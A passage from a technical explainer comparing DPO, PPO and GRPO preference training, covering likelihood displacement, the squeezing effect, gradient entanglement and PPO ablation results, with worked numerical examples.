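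A token that had probability 0.5 thus loses its own push at 0.6 if its advantage is positive, or at 0.4 if it is negative. Its probability can still move past that limit, because the gradients of other tokens change the same parameters, and because a large step can jump past the limit before clipping takes effect. If training takes only one step per batch, clipping never acts, because every ratio is 1 when the code computes the gradient. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) train this way in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, and *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) assumes one step per batch in its theory.

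### Comparing the two gradients

Both methods multiply the gradient of a log probability by a number. They differ in whose text they use and in how they calculate that number.

| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the responses | Usually a stored dataset | The policy, which writes new ones for each batch |
| Unit of credit | The response, with one weight for all its tokens | The token, with its own advantage |
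| Source of the sign | The preference label | The reward compared with the value function's prediction |
| What limits the push | A loss weight that shrinks as the margin grows | Clipping within a batch; rarer sampling and the KL penalty across batches |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the source of the responses as a core difference between DPO and reinforcement learning, and this difference affects the other rows too. DPO's labels never change, so it pushes a rejected response down throughout training, even if that response is better than anything the policy writes. PPO can push the same response up early in training and down later. A response with a reward of 0.6 has an advantage of 0.2 when the expected reward is 0.4, and an advantage of −0.2 after the policy has improved to an average of 0.8.

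DPO needs less information than PPO to set the sign of its update. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ranks training losses by how much reward information they require. PPO needs a numerical score for any response the policy might write, while DPO needs only a label for which of two responses won. The label doesn't show how much better the winner was, so DPO initially gives a near tie the same weight as an obvious difference.

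DPO and PPO differ most in what limits the downward push. Apart from general settings such as the learning rate and the length of training, DPO's only limit is the loss weight, which shrinks as the margin grows. If shared parameters cause the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses to both fall by 20 log units, the margin stays at zero and the weight doesn't shrink.

PPO's clipping applies to each token separately rather than to the response as a whole. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, once the log probability of a token with a negative advantage has fallen by about 0.22, its own term stops contributing to the gradient. But if all the tokens in a 100-token response fell that far, the response's log probability would drop by 22 in one batch. The limit resets with the next batch, because the policy that generates the new text becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

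Sampling also limits how far PPO pushes a response down. Once a response has become rare, the policy hardly ever samples it, so PPO has few chances to push it down again, whereas DPO trains on the same rejected response on every pass through the dataset. The KL penalty can reverse PPO's push, but only for text that the policy still samples. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose log probability is 5 lower than under the reference model gets a bonus of 0.5 when it is sampled.

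The policy gradient is zero when every response earns the same penalised reward, because all the advantages are zero. Setting the penalised reward equal to a constant and solving for the policy's probabilities gives $\pi^*$, the optimal policy from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. However, DPO's push on a pair with a single fixed label is not zero at any finite margin.

### Where the two updates meet

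Suppose now that DPO also learns from fresh samples. The current policy writes two responses independently, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a labeller prefers $y_1$ with probability $p_{12}$. Let $m_{12}$ be the log-ratio margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of their log probabilities. With probability $p_{12}$, DPO pushes along $g_1 - g_2$ with weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta m_{12})$. Otherwise it pushes the opposite way with weight $\beta\sigma(\beta m_{12})$. On average, the step follows

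$$\beta\,\big(p_{12} - \sigma(\beta m_{12})\big)\,(g_1 - g_2)$$

Here $\sigma(\beta m_{12})$ is the preference probability implied by the policy's log ratios, so the push is proportional to the difference between the labeller's preference and this probability.

If the policy still equals the reference model, the margin is zero and $\sigma(\beta m_{12})$ is ½. Averaging over pairs then simplifies the result, because swapping the names of the two responses flips the sign of both factors. The $g_1$ and $g_2$ terms therefore contribute equally, and the expected step follows

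$$2\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(P(y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\Big], \qquad P(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[p(y \succ y')\big]$$

This is a policy gradient. The reward is $P(y)$, the probability that the response beats another sample from the same policy, and the baseline is ½, the average of $P(y)$.

For example, take responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and Bradley–Terry rewards 0, 1 and 2. Their chances of beating a random sample are about 0.35, 0.57 and 0.76, so DPO's expected update effectively gives them advantages of −0.15, 0.07 and 0.26. A policy gradient on the rewards would use −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. The signs and order are the same, but a probability can't exceed 1, so very large rewards have less influence on DPO. Raising a response's reward lead over another response from 3 to 10 only increases its chance of winning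 from about 95% to nearly 100%.

The link also holds approximately for later steps, provided the policy keeps supplying the pairs and DPO does not differentiate through the sampling. For small margins, $\sigma(\beta m)$ is about $\tfrac{1}{2} + \beta m/4$, and the $\beta m/4$ term acts as a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta/4$ on the reward $P(y)$. If the reward differences are also small, $P(y)$ is about ½ plus a quarter of the response's advantage in raw reward. The factors of a quarter then match, so the expected DPO step points in the same direction as the gradient of the shared objective.

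Ordinary DPO satisfies the exact condition only at its first step, and only if the reference model wrote both responses. Datasets that pair a strong model's answers with a weak model's never satisfy it. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ need not be zero over text from other models, so subtracting ½ as a baseline can change the expected gradient.

### Published versions of the link

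Wu, Zhu and colleagues reached a similar result from the other side. They rewrote the policy gradient for pairs of samples, which at the first step gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r_1 - r_2)(g_1 - g_2)\big]$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards. The difference $g_1 - g_2$ is the same as in DPO, but the reward gap takes the place of DPO's weight. Their algorithm, P3O, adds clipping and needs no value function, since each response serves as the other's baseline. On a summarisation task, an online form of DPO had a KL divergence about 25% higher than P3O's at the same reward, so the weight can matter even when both methods sample their own responses.

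Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, make the connection through GRPO and add the subtitle *Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*. They consider tasks where an answer is either right, with reward 1, or wrong, with reward 0. If $k$ of the $G$ sampled answers are right, an unclipped GRPO update without length normalisation is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{g}^+ - \bar{g}^-\big)$$

where $\bar{g}^+$ and $\bar{g}^-$ are the average gradients of the right and wrong answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the factor in front as the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For 16 answers it is 0.5 when half are right, 0.24 when one is right and zero when all or none are.

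With two answers, one right and one wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1 and the update is $\tfrac{1}{2}(g^+ - g^-)$. This is the direction of a DPO update, but the weight doesn't shrink as the margin grows, and the update doesn't use a reference model. The version of GRPO that Wu, Ma and colleagues analyse also divides each response's contribution by its length, so the two answers get equal weight only if they are equally long. "Secretly DPO" is therefore a better description of the contrast between good and bad answers than of the whole algorithm.

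They tested the idea by training with groups of two instead of sixteen. The smaller groups kept 98.1% of the performance with 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time. Small groups waste more prompts, because two right answers or two wrong ones give no update. If the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, 82% of pairs give no update, compared with about 19% of groups of sixteen. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model was noisier with groups of two than with groups of four or eight.

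Papers disagree about whether to call the methods equivalent. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that unclipped GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards and DPO both add up differences of the form $g^+ - g^-$ with positive weights, and calls this pairwise equivalence. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) argues that GRPO is provably different, because its weight on a pair depends on the other responses in the group. Two responses with rewards 1.0 and 0.6 have advantages that differ by 2.0 in a group of their own, but by only about 0.89 once responses with rewards 0.3 and −0.2 join them. The two results are compatible, but sharing this form is a weak kind of equivalence, since two sums of the same differences can point in different directions if their weights differ.

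Gao and colleagues point out that when a response's reward is how often it beats the rest of its group, every win is another response's loss, so no update can raise the group's total. They describe training on such rewards as self-play, in which the policy learns to beat its own current samples. Both points also apply to the reward $P(y)$. The opponents change with every step, so $P(y)$, unlike a reward model's score, isn't a fixed target. If preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), a policy trained on $P(y)$ alone could keep shifting toward whichever response beats the one it currently favours.

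They also show that with two samples, GRPO can't learn from a bonus for giving different answers, because both responses receive the same bonus, which cancels out. In one test, they rewarded a 9-billion-parameter model for matching the spread of human answers to opinion questions. GRPO with two samples per question collapsed onto the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 after.

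Fresh sampling also doesn't make the DPO loss a reliable measure of how often a model wins. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs two policies and evaluates both with online samples and exact preference probabilities. The policy with the lower DPO loss (0.51 against 0.78) beats the original model 54% of the time, while the other beats it 67%. The policy-gradient link concerns the direction of a step near the reference model, and these two policies have already moved away from that model. At that distance, the loss also depends on how well the log ratios reproduce the preference probabilities, and a policy can reproduce them better without winning more often.

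## Why can DPO make the preferred answer less likely?

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely because the model uses the same parameters for both answers, so an update that lowers the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of the preferred one. The loss still improves as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

*Unintentional Unalignment* defines likelihood displacement as what happens when training reduces the preference loss but also lowers the average log probability of the chosen responses in the dataset. Since probabilities add up to one, other responses gain whatever the chosen ones lose. The paper calls displacement benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, moving probability from "No" to "no" is benign, but moving it to "Yes" is catastrophic because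 that reverses the answer.

### One prompt and one-token answers

Earlier explanations blamed factors such as limited model capacity, long answers and conflicts between training examples. To exclude the last two, *Unintentional Unalignment* ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with answers one token long. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply whether it agreed. Each model was first fine-tuned for one epoch on the preferred tokens, then trained with DPO on a randomly chosen prompt. The results were averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

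| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability, start → low point | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "No"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
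| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The chosen token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. These are the largest falls at any point in training, so the fall by the end of each run may have been smaller. The biggest, in Llama-3-8B, was fairly harmless because the probability moved from one form of "Yes" to others. A tokeniser treats "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front as different tokens. In the catastrophic cases, the two answers in the pair had similar meanings. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes", which wasn't in the pair.

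Most of the chosen tokens started with probabilities near 1, so they had little room to rise. But the researchers found similar results in models trained without the fine-tuning stage, and with IPO, a related preference loss.

### How a third answer can gain

A language model condenses the prompt and the tokens so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$ (or hidden embedding), which it uses to compute the next token's probabilities. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $W_z$ (or unembedding), and the token's logit is the dot product $W_z \cdot h$. Changing $h$ changes the logits of all tokens at once, and by similar amounts for tokens with similar output vectors.

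The theory in *Unintentional Unalignment* treats $h$ as something training can adjust directly. This ignores how the earlier layers produce it, but makes the algebra manageable. For a pair of one-token answers, a DPO step moves $h$ along $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. If the output vectors stay fixed, the log probability of any token $z$ then changes by

$$\Delta \log \pi(z) \approx \eta w\,\big(W_z - \bar W\big)\cdot\big(W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\big)$$

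where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $w$ the loss weight and $\bar W$ the average output vector, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The term with $\bar W$ is the same for every token. So the tokens that gain most are those whose output vectors point most strongly along the difference $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. One of the paper's theorems states this for every token outside the pair, and it holds even if the output vectors train too.

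Another theorem concerns the chosen token itself. Its log probability is pushed down more strongly as this quantity grows:

$$W_{y^+}\cdot W_{y^-} \;+ \sum_{z \neq y^+,\,y^-} \pi(z)\; W_z \cdot \big(W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\big)$$

The first part measures how similar the two answers are. The second part is large when other likely tokens lie along the direction of the update.

This suggests why training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" is dangerous. Output vectors tend to encode meaning, so subtracting one negative word's vector from another's removes much of their shared meaning, including the negation. What remains may have little to do with saying no. The researchers found that the difference often had a large component at right angles to the chosen token's vector, so a step along the difference can favour unrelated or opposite words.

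### A worked example with three responses

This constructed example treats each of three whole responses to a harmful prompt as a single token with a fixed output vector. Training changes only the hidden vector $h$. A good refusal has output vector $(1, 0)$, a weaker refusal has $(1, -1)$, and harmful compliance has $(-1, 2)$. With $h \approx (1.65, 1.10)$, the three responses have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the average output vector, weighted by these probabilities, is $(0.6, 0.2)$.

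Suppose DPO trains on the two refusals, with the good one chosen. The hidden vector moves along $(1,0) - (1,-1) = (0,1)$. For the good refusal, $W - \bar W$ is $(0.4, -0.2)$, and its dot product with $(0,1)$ is −0.2. The same calculation gives −1.2 for the weaker refusal and +1.8 for compliance. With $\eta w = 0.1$, compliance rises from 20% to about 24%, while the good refusal falls from 60% to about 58.5%. The loss still falls, because the margin between the two refusals has grown. The output vectors are fixed in this example, so the update direction never changes. If training continued, the probability of compliance would approach 1 while the loss approached zero.

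The next calculation uses the exact expected policy gradient on the same model, with rewards of 1 for the good refusal, 0 for the weaker one and −1 for compliance. The average reward is 0.4. The gradient sums the three responses' contributions, weighted by probability and reward, and moves the hidden vector along $(0.56, -0.48)$. The last column below shows DPO again, but with compliance as the rejected response.

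| Response | DPO, good over weaker refusal | Policy gradient | DPO, good refusal over compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good refusal | −0.2 | +0.32 | +1.2 |
| Weaker refusal | −1.2 | +0.80 | +3.2 |
| Harmful compliance | +1.8 | −1.76 | −6.8 |

The numbers are changes in log probability, in units of $\eta w$ for DPO and $\eta$ for the policy gradient, so only their signs and proportions can be compared across columns. The policy gradient has side effects too. Because the two refusals have similar vectors, it raises the probability of the weaker one, even though that response earns less than the average reward.

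The choice of which responses to compare matters here as much as the loss. DPO makes compliance less likely when compliance is the rejected response. It would also do so on average if the policy wrote both responses in every pair and a labeller always ranked them correctly. The first step would then change the three log probabilities in proportion to +0.35, +0.83 and −1.89, close to the proportions for the policy gradient.

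Reinforcement learning can also make compliance more likely, as DPO does, when the sample is small. If GRPO draws two responses and they are the two refusals, its update points in exactly the direction of the first column. A group of eight samples contains no compliant response about 17% of the time.

The result also depends on keeping the output vectors fixed. If they trained at the same learning rate as the hidden vector, the first column would become about +2.15, −6.69 and +0.23. The good refusal would rise, and compliance would rise only slightly. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of the result for the opposite extreme, where the hidden vector is frozen and only the output layer learns. A step on a one-token pair then raises the chosen token and lowers the rejected one, as in the earlier model with a separate logit for each response. Training a real network changes both the output layer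 and the layers before it, and we can't tell from the algebra alone which effect is stronger.

### Longer answers and gradient entanglement

The example also meets Yuan and colleagues' condition for a fall in the chosen log probability, because the dot product of the two refusals' gradients is 0.4, which exceeds the squared norm of the good refusal's gradient, 0.2. The change in each response's log probability depends on the other response's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this "gradient entanglement" and show that it affects any loss built on a margin between the two log probabilities, including DPO's.

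Entanglement can also make both responses more likely. For safety training, this may be worse than losing some of the chosen response's probability, since the aim is often to stop the model from producing the rejected one. In preference training on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, Yuan and colleagues observed cases where the two log probabilities rose together and cases where they fell together. With standard DPO, they tended to fall.

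To explain why longer answers become entangled, they consider two responses that differ by one word in the middle and then continue with the same words. DPO pushes the probability of those later words up after the chosen word and down after the rejected one, and the downward push is often stronger.

Suppose the word "sentiment" has probability 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.6 after "Negative". The gradient of a token's log probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, so DPO pushes the logit up in proportion to 0.1 after "Positive" and down in proportion to 0.4 after "Negative". If the model uses enough of the same parameters in both contexts, the update makes "sentiment" less likely in both. Each additional shared word further lowers the probability of the chosen answer. This argument assumes that the shared ending is more predictable after the chosen word than after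 the rejected one, which may not be true of every pair.

Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen answer became more likely. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the chosen one became less likely, and the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement" reduced its probability further. The gradients of the contrasting words pointed in partly opposite directions, while those of some shared words were almost parallel.

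The one-token result seems to conflict with the previous experiments, where "Yes" lost probability even when it was preferred over "No". The two sets of experiments used different models and different amounts of data, so we can't tell which difference matters. Together, they show that DPO sometimes, but not always, makes a preferred one-token answer less likely.

### Predicting which pairs cause displacement

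*Unintentional Unalignment* extends its theory to longer responses by comparing hidden vectors at every position. Its third theorem has two sets of terms. Similarity between the hidden vectors of the chosen and rejected responses usually pushes the chosen response down, while similarity among the chosen response's own hidden vectors usually pushes it up. The signs depend on coefficients computed from the model's next-token probabilities, which the researchers found to be mostly positive in practice. Setting all of them to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

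$$\text{CHES}(y^+, y^-) = H^+ \cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

Here $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The formula has the same form as the entanglement condition, but with hidden vectors in place of gradients. It takes much less computation because it needs only a forward pass.

To test the CHES score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They took subsets of 512 pairs around the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles and ran DPO separately on each. On UltraFeedback, the change in the chosen responses' average log probability was worse at each higher percentile. On low-scoring subsets, the chosen responses became more likely. Two simpler measures failed the same test: edit distance, which counts the changes needed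 to turn one text into the other, and the similarity of the two responses' final hidden vectors.

CHES may predict displacement well partly because it reflects response length. The rejected response was often longer than the chosen one in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring pairs. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the dot products between hidden vectors of different responses were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. Neither of the simpler measures shows how well the difference in length alone would predict displacement. The researchers used a length-normalised version of CHES to filter refusal data.

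The theory also shows that adding training pairs can make a chosen response's probability fall further, most obviously when the same response is rejected in another pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related case in which a fall is legitimate. Under its theorem, a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the current policy, and lowers it otherwise. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons should therefore lose probability if the policy's log ratios imply that it wins 80%. The theorem doesn't apply any update to responses outside the dataset, so it can't explain how "Yes" gains probability from a comparison of "No" and "Never".

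Displacement also occurs on examples the model didn't train on. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO on held-out pairs and found that both chosen and rejected responses had become much less likely. Simple memorisation of the training pairs is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, likelihoods alone don't show whether the text that became more likely was worse.

### The squeezing effect

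Ren and Sutherland (2024) argue in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that when training pushes down a token that was already unlikely, most of the displaced probability moves to whichever token was most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

Under the softmax function, training that only pushes one token down raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the logit of the most likely one rises most. Suppose four tokens have separate logits and probabilities 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. In units of $\eta w$, the log probability of the most likely token rises by about 0.10, while that of the rejected token falls by about 1.79. The two middle tokens also fall, by about 0.75 and 0.76, although nothing in the training data counted against them. If training pushes down the most likely token instead, the log probabilities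 of the other three all rise, by between 0.10 and 0.14.

Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that such a step always lowers the probability of the rejected token and raises that of the most likely alternative. They describe the other effects as trends. Tokens tend to gain probability if they were already likely and lose it if they were unlikely, and the effect is stronger when the distribution is more concentrated or the rejected token is less likely.

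These results concern negative learning alone. In DPO, positive learning cancels the side effects of negative learning if both answers are single tokens with separate logits, so no squeezing occurs. In longer responses, the side effects can't cancel this way because the contexts differ once the responses diverge. After that point, the tokens of the rejected response receive only a downward push, which concentrates probability on the most likely next token at each position. Shared parameters can spread this effect to other contexts. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that combining positive and negative learning is more complicated than their one-token analysis.

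They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen models, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked how likely the models were to produce the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of each, and unrelated text. Almost all of these became less likely during DPO. Paraphrases of the chosen response fell faster than the chosen response itself but more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one, so the update did spread to similar text.

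The exception was the greedy response. Ren and Sutherland fed the model the chosen response one token at a time and added up the log probabilities of the most likely next token at each position. Over eight epochs, this total rose from −113 to −63. For comparison, the log probability of the chosen response rose from −130 to −90 during supervised fine-tuning. The rise in the total is good evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated. But each prediction follows the chosen text, and the most likely token at each position can change during training. The total therefore doesn't track the probability of one fixed answer, and its rise doesn't show that the answers the model would write became worse.

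An experiment by Ren and Sutherland also supports this explanation. If the damage comes from pushing down unlikely text, making the rejected responses more likely beforehand should reduce it, so they fine-tuned a model on both chosen and rejected responses before running ordinary DPO. The probability of the other tracked responses then fell more slowly, and the greedy response's log probability dropped at the start of DPO instead of rising. With ChatGPT as judge, this model won about 47% of comparisons with the standard one before DPO and 69% after four epochs. With Claude as judge, it won 60% after four epochs.

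The theory also predicts that the preferred response loses more probability when the data are off-policy, since rejected responses from another source are often unlikely under the policy. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *3D-Properties*, using a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Eight of the responses appeared in the training pairs, as either chosen or rejected, and two did not. The chosen responses first became more likely, then less likely, and probability moved to the two unseen responses. The decline was mild when chosen and rejected responses started at a probability of 0.12, to imitate on-policy data, and stronger when responses started at 0.02.

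Yan and colleagues explain the decline with the derivatives of the loss with respect to the probabilities, an explanation that has the same coordinate problem as the gradient-field argument. Their observation is more useful, and it doesn't quite fit the squeezing effect either. In the on-policy setting, the eight trained responses held 0.96 of the probability at the start, so the two unseen responses had only about 0.02 each, yet both gained probability. Which responses gain therefore depends on the network's geometry and on which responses the data push down, as well as on which were most likely before training.

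*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* cautions that squeezing describes a single update. Each update tends to move probability toward whichever output is currently most likely, but that output can change as positive and negative learning interact over thousands of steps, so training doesn't necessarily move toward one fixed output.

### Does the same thing happen with GRPO and PPO?

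Any method that lowers the probability of some text by updating shared parameters can also affect text it was supposed to encourage, so these mechanisms are not specific to DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that such negative updates also occur in GRPO and in machine unlearning, which is meant to make a model forget something.

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in GRPO on mathematics problems. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. For each question, they restored the original model, made one GRPO update and measured how the log probability of the correct answers changed. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct answers became less likely for a substantial share of questions. In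 two Qwen models, many of the increases in log probability were very small.

Deng and colleagues call this "lazy likelihood displacement". The term is broader than likelihood displacement because it also covers correct answers whose likelihood rises by less than a small threshold. A small rise is less of a problem than a fall, so the two findings shouldn't count as equally strong evidence.

When Deng and colleagues set all negative advantages to zero, the correct answers usually gained much more, often several times as much. This points to negative learning as the cause. The worst-affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. In one example, where the model had to count the odd primes below 30, a wrong answer listed the primes correctly and gave sensible steps, but left out 29 at the end and got eight instead of nine. GRPO penalised the mistake along with the correct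 steps, which the right answers also used.

Their theory extends the third theorem of *Unintentional Unalignment* from a pair to a group, and gives a risk score that is again based on the similarity of hidden vectors. On 57 competition questions, five of the ten (50%) with the highest risk scores were also among the ten with the smallest likelihood gains. A random ranking would match 17.5% on average. On 47 questions with another model, the overlap was 60%, against 21.3% for chance.

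Negative learning still helped. For a few questions, removing it made the likelihood of correct answers rise less. After full training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 41.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with ordinary GRPO and 39.8% with positive learning only. A method can therefore slow the rise in the likelihood of correct answers and still produce the better model, presumably because suppressing errors also helps.

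Later work finds related effects in GRPO, which trains on answers sampled from the current policy. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call a search tool. It finds that the fall in likelihood is worse when the model considered the wrong answers unlikely, and when their hidden vectors resemble those of correct answers. *SPS* (2026) reports squeezing, where penalties on unlikely tokens concentrate probability on tokens that already dominate. It connects this to a limit on exploration, measured by whether any of 128 attempts at a question succeeds. So sampling from the current policy doesn't remove the problem, although it should make very unlikely rejected text less common.

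The evidence about PPO is more indirect. Yan and colleagues claim that methods with a separate reward model avoid the decline they found in DPO. But they base this on the balanced derivatives of the reward model's loss, which describe how the reward model learns, not how the policy's probabilities change when PPO later trains it. In PPO, lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage changes parameters that also affect other text, as lowering the probability of a rejected response does in DPO. Clipping limits the token's own gradient but not these side effects.

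PPO can correct such side effects in a way that offline DPO cannot. If an update makes harmful compliance more likely, the policy will sample it more often, and a reward model that detects it will give it a low score. In the three-response example, compliance that had risen to 24% would make up almost a quarter of the next samples, each with a reward of −1. Offline DPO would train only on the two refusals, so the compliant response would never be scored.

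## What do the parts of PPO do?

A PPO gradient is a sum over tokens, so one way to study PPO's parts is to sort the tokens into groups and measure which way each group pushes the model. Another way is to change a piece of the algorithm, train again and compare the finished models.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did both in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, which they later revised and renamed *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. The revised version keeps the comparison of positive and negative advantages and reports the same pattern in GRPO. It drops the analysis by advantage size and the experiments that removed groups of tokens from PPO, so those results appear only in the first version.

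### Positive and negative advantages

The first version mainly used Pythia-2.8B, an open model with no earlier preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, the policy wrote one response of up to 256 tokens to each prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored each response. Every 400 steps, Wang and colleagues compared the PPO update with the update that would make the finished model's own responses more likely. The dot product of the two, or endpoint score, is positive when PPO moves the model toward those responses and negative when it moves the model away from them.

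Tokens with positive advantages had positive scores throughout training, and tokens with negative advantages had negative ones. The two nearly cancelled, leaving a total slightly below zero. Wang and colleagues originally concluded that positive learning sets PPO's targets, while negative learning maintains exploration by keeping the policy from settling on them. The revised version says only that the scores are consistent with a role in exploration, and it notes that this interpretation may change.

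The policy's sampling method may explain part of the pattern. Wang and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9, which leaves out the least likely tokens at each position. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Top-p sampling would pick the first two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and never the third. If training pushed up every sampled token equally, the three logits would change on average by about +0.07, +0.03 and −0.10 (in units of the learning rate), so the distribution would become more concentrated.

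The finished model's responses came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Raising the probability of sampled text could therefore move the model toward those responses even if the advantages were random, and lowering it could move the model away from them. Without the truncation, both effects would average to zero. Repeating the measurement with shuffled advantages would show how much of the score comes from the rewards.

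The gaps between measurements also add some uncertainty. The revised version proves that a score keeps its sign between checkpoints if the gradients change slowly enough, but notes that this may fail when PPO's samples or advantages change. It doesn't show that the intervals in the experiments met the condition.

### Large and small advantages

In the first version, Wang and colleagues also sorted tokens into thirds by the size of their advantage, ignoring its sign.

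| Third | Average advantage | Endpoint score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Negative | Negative, the strongest of the three |
| Middle | Positive | Negative |
| Bottom | Near zero | Near zero |

The result for the bottom third is unsurprising, because tokens with small advantages barely affect the gradient. If advantages followed a bell curve centred on zero, the top third would carry about 63% of the total weight and the bottom third about 9%.

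The middle third looks stranger because its average advantage was positive but its score was negative. Wang and colleagues suggest that these choices once earned a good reward, but the policy later replaced them with better ones. A simpler explanation is that the middle third contains tokens with positive and negative advantages. A negative minority could make the group's score negative while the majority made its average advantage positive. Sorting tokens by both sign and size would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

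Wang and colleagues then trained PPO, leaving out one group at a time. The win rate fell when they removed the top third, and training became unstable when they removed the middle third. They inferred that the top third drives exploration and the middle third stabilises training.

The averages in the table suggest a more mechanical cause. PPO code usually shifts the advantages in a batch so that they average zero. If it then drops a group with a negative average, the remaining advantages average more than zero, and the policy mostly learns to repeat its own samples. Dropping a group with a positive average has the opposite effect, and the policy mostly learns to avoid its own samples. An appendix to the first version shows why the second case is riskier. In a simplified model, a small deviation from the target distribution shrinks exponentially under positive learning and grows exponentially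 under negative learning. Testing whether these tokens matter for any other reason would require recentring the advantages after removing each group.

### Slightly weaker negative learning

The removals suggested that a milder change might help, so Wang and colleagues tried two. Controlled PPO reduces the weight of either the top or the middle third. Reducing the top third's weight worked better. That group's average advantage is negative, so this mostly weakens negative learning. Hybrid PPO multiplies all negative advantages by a factor that periodically falls below 1.

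They measured win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where a judge model compared each answer with one from the supervised model. The table gives averages over five runs with the best settings for each method.

| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 56.0% | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Controlled PPO | 57.8% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| Hybrid PPO | 56.9% | 61.2% | 57.0% |

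The gains are 1.8 and 0.9 percentage points on Pythia, about 1.4 on Llama, and between 4 and 5 on Qwen. The standard deviations between runs are 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the random seed is unlikely to explain the gains. But AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone gives a win rate near 56% a standard error of about 1.7 points. Comparing two methods on the same prompts is more precise, though it's unclear by how much. The variants also have extra settings to tune, and picking the best of several settings raises a score even if the underlying idea has no effect.

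The small size of the changes in hybrid PPO is another reason to doubt that exploration explains its four-point gain on Qwen. In the three Pythia settings that Wang and colleagues present as representative, the weight of negative advantages drops by 1% to 8% on a quarter to a half of the steps, which averages to 2% or less over training. In the three Qwen settings, the average reduction is below 0.5%. The table may use other settings, but if the gain came from settings close to these, it is hard to believe that such a small change in exploration caused it.

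Performance declined with larger reductions, when the factor dropped by half or each weak phase lasted 400 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on responses that happened to score well early on.

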